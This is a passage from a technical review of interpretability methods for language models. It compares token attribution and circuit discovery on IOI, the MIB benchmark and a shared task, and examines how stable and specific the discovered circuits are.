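The patched heads and random heads have nearly the same combined score, and ablating the random heads did slightly more damage. Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup heads, which fits what Wang and colleagues found when they removed the name movers. The perfect sufficiency score doesn't show that the six heads can do the task alone, because it comes from adding up their separate contributions rather than running the model with only those heads. The experiment shows that measures designed for tokens can be applied to heads, but it includes no IG or SHAP scores, so it can't be used to rank the two families.

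*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* analyzed the same mistakes with a heat map and an attribution graph. The researchers collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and kept about 200 in which they could identify the first wrong token and a correct alternative. They then used AttnLRP to trace the logit difference between the two tokens back to the prompt for the heat map, and through the hidden state at each layer and position for the graph.

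On instruction following, coding and long agent tasks, the heat map alone revealed a likely cause in most cases. Usually the model had given too little weight to a relevant word, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any. The graph helped with some of the rest. In one case, the model should have started its answer with a double angle bracket but wrote "First". The graph showed the bracket's influence rising from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16, before later layers added more support for "First". Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. For example, neither method could show why a model continued "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" with a 0 instead of a 1.

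These results are more realistic than any on IOI, but two of the researchers judged by eye whether an explanation was clear, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The study also kept only failures with one decisive token, which may have favoured the heat maps. The graph was a finer breakdown of the same AttnLRP scores, so the study compared two levels of detail, not attribution with intervention.

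### Checking token scores against the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit offers a more objective check because researchers know what the second "John" does. The S-inhibition heads read it and direct the name movers' attention away from "John". A faithful token score should therefore give the second "John" little credit for predicting "John", even though name movers normally copy the names they attend to.

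Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested this on 100 prompts with GPT-2 small. They also used control prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave", in which no name repeats. Let $c$ be the credit "Alice" gets for predicting "Alice", which includes simple copying. Let $b$ be the credit the same word gets for predicting "John", which measures the effect of its position alone. If $s$ is the credit the second "John" gets for predicting "John" in the original prompt, the strength of the suppression is

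$$E = \frac{c-s}{c-b}.$$

A value of 0 means copying is fully preserved, and 1 means suppression has cancelled it. Credits in the table are percentages of the total positive credit in a prompt. UNPACK, the method the paper introduces, follows credit back through attention heads and MLPs while holding attention weights and activations at their values from the original run.

| Method | Copying, $c$ | Position alone, $b$ | Second "John", $s$ | Suppression, $E$ |
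|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 1.09 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes (IFR) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 | Undefined |

CP-LRP detects less suppression than AttnLRP, probably because it passes no relevance through the attention weights. IFR, which scores connections by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, gives "Alice" the same credit whichever name it is explaining.

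Some of the apparent suppression may arise because the original prompt contains "John" twice, so the two occurrences have to share the credit for predicting that name, while "Alice" occurs only once. Chen, Plaat and van Stein acknowledge that nobody knows the correct amount of credit, and they don't claim that a higher $E$ makes a method better. The test can identify a method that misses the suppression completely, but it can't rank the methods that detect it.

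All four methods passed an ordinary removal test on 300 sentences. The gap between removing the least important tokens first and removing the most important first was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for IFR, 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP, compared with −0.001 for a random order. IFR nearly tied for first even though its scores don't depend on the word being explained. So a method can do very well on token removal and still be unable to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John".

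UNPACK also records the route that each piece of credit takes. Among the heads that feed the name movers' queries, it ranked an S-inhibition head first on typical prompts and found one on every prompt. Among the heads that feed the name movers' keys, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10. This matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. A single score per token could not show this difference between queries and keys.

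UNPACK gave high credit to heads in the first layer on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. The method calculates its scores without counterfactual prompts, but the researchers had to compare the original prompts with controls, in which no name was repeated, to tell this background contribution from the indirect object identification (IOI) mechanism. In layers 2 to 6, the known IOI components appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls, while the first layer barely changed.

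Researchers can also create a ground truth. To test explanations of the input, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that they knew which features a model had to use. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and extracted rationales. For circuits, Gupta and colleagues (2024) introduced InterpBench, which contains models trained to implement known circuits. Such models would be good for testing both families together, since their designers know which inputs and which circuit edges are important.

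### What MIB measures

MIB is the broadest comparison of mechanistic methods so far, although it doesn't include token attribution. Its four tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each tested on tasks it can do reasonably well. Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual for every prompt so that all the methods explain the same change in behaviour.

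A method first ranks the model's edges. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measures the faithfulness ratio of each. If $f(k)$ is the ratio for a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is perfect. If every circuit has a ratio of 0.8, CPR is 0.8 and CMD is 0.2. If every circuit has a ratio of 1.5, perhaps because the circuits leave out the negative name movers, CPR rises to 1.5 but CMD worsens to 0.5. CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

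Both scores give most of their weight to large circuits, so a good CMD shows that a method ranks edges well overall, but not that any circuit small enough to read is faithful. If a method's circuits recover none of the model's behavior until they contain the whole model, CMD is 0.75 with straight lines between the measured sizes, almost exactly what random circuits score. If they instead fail completely up to 1% of the edges and match the model from 2% upwards, CMD is less than 0.02, close to a perfect score. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, more than most people could make sense of.

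### Exact patching against its approximations

The table gives CMD for seven methods. The last column gives results for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench. It shows the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so higher is better and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | IOI, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
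|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | 0.36 | Not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not run | 0.20 | Not run | 0.74 |
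| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average across CMD and CPR. Exact patching, which EAP-IG approximates, did very well on IOI with GPT-2 small, but with Qwen it did much worse than EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts. They also suggest that the effect of changing one edge at a time, as exact patching does, may not predict what happens when the benchmark removes many edges together.

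The first reason doesn't easily explain the result on the known circuit. Using too few prompts should add noise and move the score towards 0.5, but exact patching scored 0.28, so it tended to rank the true edges below the others. The OR gates in earlier experiments make the second reason more convincing, because single patches miss important parts there. But it can't be the whole explanation, since EAP and EAP-IG also score edges separately, and UGS, which learns a mask over many edges at once, wasn't the best method either.

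Despite these results, approximation is not generally more reliable than patching. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied how language models close nested parentheses and found that EAP and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers went back to activation patching and accepted a circuit only if it recovered 90% of the correct answer's logit. A few exact patches are still worth running on a new task, even when EAP-IG has worked well on others.

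IFR is one of the few methods that have been tested on both tokens and circuits. It nearly tied for first in Chen, Plaat and van Stein's removal test, but on MIB it was far behind the gradient methods, and for Llama on IOI it was worse than random. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different text and Mueller and colleagues had to adapt IFR to their definition of a circuit. Still, a method that ranks tokens well won't necessarily rank edges well. IG's results on tokens vary a lot between models, but on edges it is near the top of MIB. The baseline may be part of the reason, since EAP-IG starts from a matched prompt and IG on tokens usually starts from zero vectors.

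MIB's second track uses interchange interventions to test how well different units carry a named variable, such as the position of the right answer. When the variable was the answer to an easy science question in Gemma, swapping selected neurons succeeded 82% of the time and swapping SAE features 70%, averaged over layers. When it was a city's country in Llama, the figures were 53% and 50%. The same procedure selected the units in each case, so the features gave no advantage over neurons. The SAEs were general-purpose ones that other teams had released. One trained for these tasks might do better, but a researcher with a new question will often have only a general-purpose SAE.

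### Gains in the BlackboxNLP competition

A 2025 workshop on interpreting language models invited other teams to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both forms of EAP-IG and a learned mask. On IOI with GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs and 2.30 for exact patching.

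A second team recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, since these seemed to help on some samples and hurt on others. Together with a better procedure for choosing edges, this gave the lowest or joint-lowest CMD on IOI for three of the four models, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 small but 0.57 with Qwen, much like exact patching.

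Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. Many combinations of method and model are missing, and nobody compared running times. One team entered the other track, and its best methods improved on distributed alignment search for Llama. For example, success at swapping a city's continent rose from 75% to 84%. One of these methods trains a small nonlinear network to find the variable, and the organisers warn that such a network may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

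### How much a circuit depends on the prompts

A high faithfulness score would be less useful if another sample of prompts led to a different circuit. The choice of ablation alone makes a large difference to the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in 2024 that metrics for evaluating circuits are not robust, and later papers cite their work as evidence that results depend on how researchers perturb the model. In MIB, on IOI with GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it scored edges against counterfactual activations and 0.29 with average activations. The benchmark tests all circuits with counterfactual activations, which favours methods that also use them to find the circuit.

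Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced instability from single patches to whole circuits. They first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on many prompts. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. An edge with an average effect of 0.10 would therefore have an effect closer to 0.05 or 0.15 on many prompts. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation added noise.

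Some of the variation in exact effects is probably real. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used SAE features to study IOI and found that the mechanism depends on the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", the correct answer, Mary, comes straight after "and", and the name movers can use a feature that marks this position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", Mary comes first, so this feature doesn't help. Averaging over both kinds of prompt gives the edges involved a moderate score that isn't accurate for either kind. Apart from this dependence on name order, the features agreed well with Wang and colleagues' heads.

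The average can also be reliable when scores vary between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to about 10% of the mean, which is accurate enough to identify the strongest edges. The remaining error matters more for the many edges close to the cut-off, where a small change in score decides whether an edge is in the circuit.

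To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table shows averages over GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and the tasks they tested. The error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

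| What changed | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an overlap of 0.561 and about 88% at 0.79, so rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did. The lower error for paraphrases is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, a task whose circuits had errors of about 0.75 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The Llama circuits were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. Circuits in larger models may also be less stable, though Llama 3.2 1B is still small.

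Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. None of the three averages in the table reaches that level.

### Different settings and different edges

Changing the settings made a much larger difference. On the greater-than task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. One version summed the scores across prompts and patched with average activations, while the other took the median score and patched with counterfactual activations.

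The low overlap partly reflects the circuits' sizes. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the whole smaller one. An overlap of 0.086 means that they shared three edges, which is still low because the other seven edges of the smaller circuit were missing from the larger one.

The two circuits worked about equally well, with errors of 0.20 and 0.19. This supports the most common defence of circuit discovery, that different edges can serve the same function. GPT-2's backup heads and ACDC's tendency to keep only one of two interchangeable inputs show how this could happen. Méloux and colleagues also allow that, since their measure counts every edge equally, a stable core of important edges could remain while minor ones change.

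Equal error rates don't prove that two circuits have the same function. Two circuits that are each wrong on 20% of prompts may be wrong on different prompts or in different ways. A better test would compare their answers prompt by prompt, then remove the shared and unshared edges separately.

The defence is also weaker on the other tasks. For IOI in the same model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. One pair of circuits shared only one edge. Circuits that fail this often aren't evidence that IOI has several good explanations. They may be too small, since Hanna and colleagues needed hundreds of edges for good results on some tasks in GPT-2 small.

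Circuits may be unstable because of sampling noise, which should shrink as researchers add prompts. They may also be unstable because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Adding prompts won't remove this second kind of instability. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that non-identifiability occurs in tiny networks, where they could test every candidate circuit. In language models, they have measured instability but haven't shown how much of it is due to non-identifiability.

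### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can also be stable because it contains parts the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits.

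Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Specificity is measured by ablating a task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other five tasks. The gap is the difference between the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
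| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B gave results much like those for neurons.

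The size of the units explains a lot of this. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 attention heads and MLP layers in total, so a tenth of them is about 23. With EAP-IG, more than 90% of the units in the Gemma circuits were MLP layers, and the model has only 26 of those, so circuits for any two tasks will overlap heavily. Removing most of a model's MLP layers will also damage almost anything it does.

Changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Li and Subramani note that earlier studies took shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Their results make that inference unsafe unless the components are also less important for unrelated tasks.

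*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment, which seems at first to contradict the lack of specificity. It used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the circuits' faithfulness when counterfactual values replace everything outside the circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on IOI |
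|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| IOI | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.84 |

These circuits look highly specific, since the arithmetic circuit recovers almost no IOI performance. But this experiment tests whether a circuit is enough for a task, while Li and Subramani tested what happens when the circuit is removed. Both results can be true, because two tasks may need the same MLP layers but different connections between them. Removing the shared layers would then harm both tasks, but keeping only one task's connections wouldn't restore the other task.

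In the last row, the mixed prompts gave one circuit that worked well on two unrelated tasks, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a set of prompts has a single mechanism. IOI prompts with the names in different orders may be a milder case of the same problem.

### Finding circuits without counterfactual prompts

If the choice of counterfactual is one source of instability, a method that doesn't need one could help. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, replace counterfactual prompts with paraphrases. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, has three stages:

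1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its weights for several paraphrases of each prompt, and average them. Differences due only to wording should partly cancel.
2. For each layer's attention heads, and separately for its MLP, find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these averages. The calculation uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors.
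3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how well the gradients in its group agree across prompts.

The method performed about as well as or better than EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. In GPT-2 small, its top ten selections for IOI matched heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. These results don't establish that it solves the stability problem, because both models are small and finding known heads doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, as Hanna and colleagues showed for EAP. The evaluation also depends on the choice of counterfactual, because it replaces activations with ones from corrupted prompts. Averaging over paraphrases should make the ranking less sensitive to wording, and repeating the search on resampled prompts, as Méloux and colleagues did, would show by how much.

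### How stable token scores are

IG token scores don't vary with the sample of prompts, because IG explains one prompt at a time, and repeating the calculation with the same settings gives the same scores. But the scores depend heavily on those settings. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed instead of scoring them, nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed. Two lists of five tokens have a Jaccard overlap of 0.43 if they share three tokens and 0.25 if they share two. Both values are within the range of 0.09 to 0.57 that Méloux and colleagues found when they changed the settings for the greater-than circuit.

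The same overlap is weaker evidence of agreement for tokens than for edges. In a prompt of 16 tokens, two random lists of five share between one and two tokens on average, so an overlap of two may be due to chance. Two random circuits of 20 edges in GPT-2 small would almost never share any, so an overlap of three edges is far more than chance would predict.

Nguyen's token maps differ because they are answers to different questions, and circuits found with different counterfactuals may differ for the same reason. This doesn't explain differences between circuits when the only change is taking the median of the scores instead of their sum, or using a different sample of prompts.

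Both kinds of explanation can change when the model does. Trinh and colleagues studied rankings of passages and found that further training changed them considerably. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these heads didn't attend to the two names. An explanation of one version of a model needs checking before anyone applies it to the next version.

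Low scores seem to be the least reliable in both families. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared IG scores with the effects of ablating tokens in responses from Gemma 4 E4B and a version of Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. When the researchers looked more closely at ten responses from each model, they found a lower correlation if they included every token. They suspect that noise lowered it, because most tokens have scores close to zero. The sample is small, but the edges whose EAP-IG scores kept changing sign in the BlackboxNLP competition suggest a similar problem in circuits.
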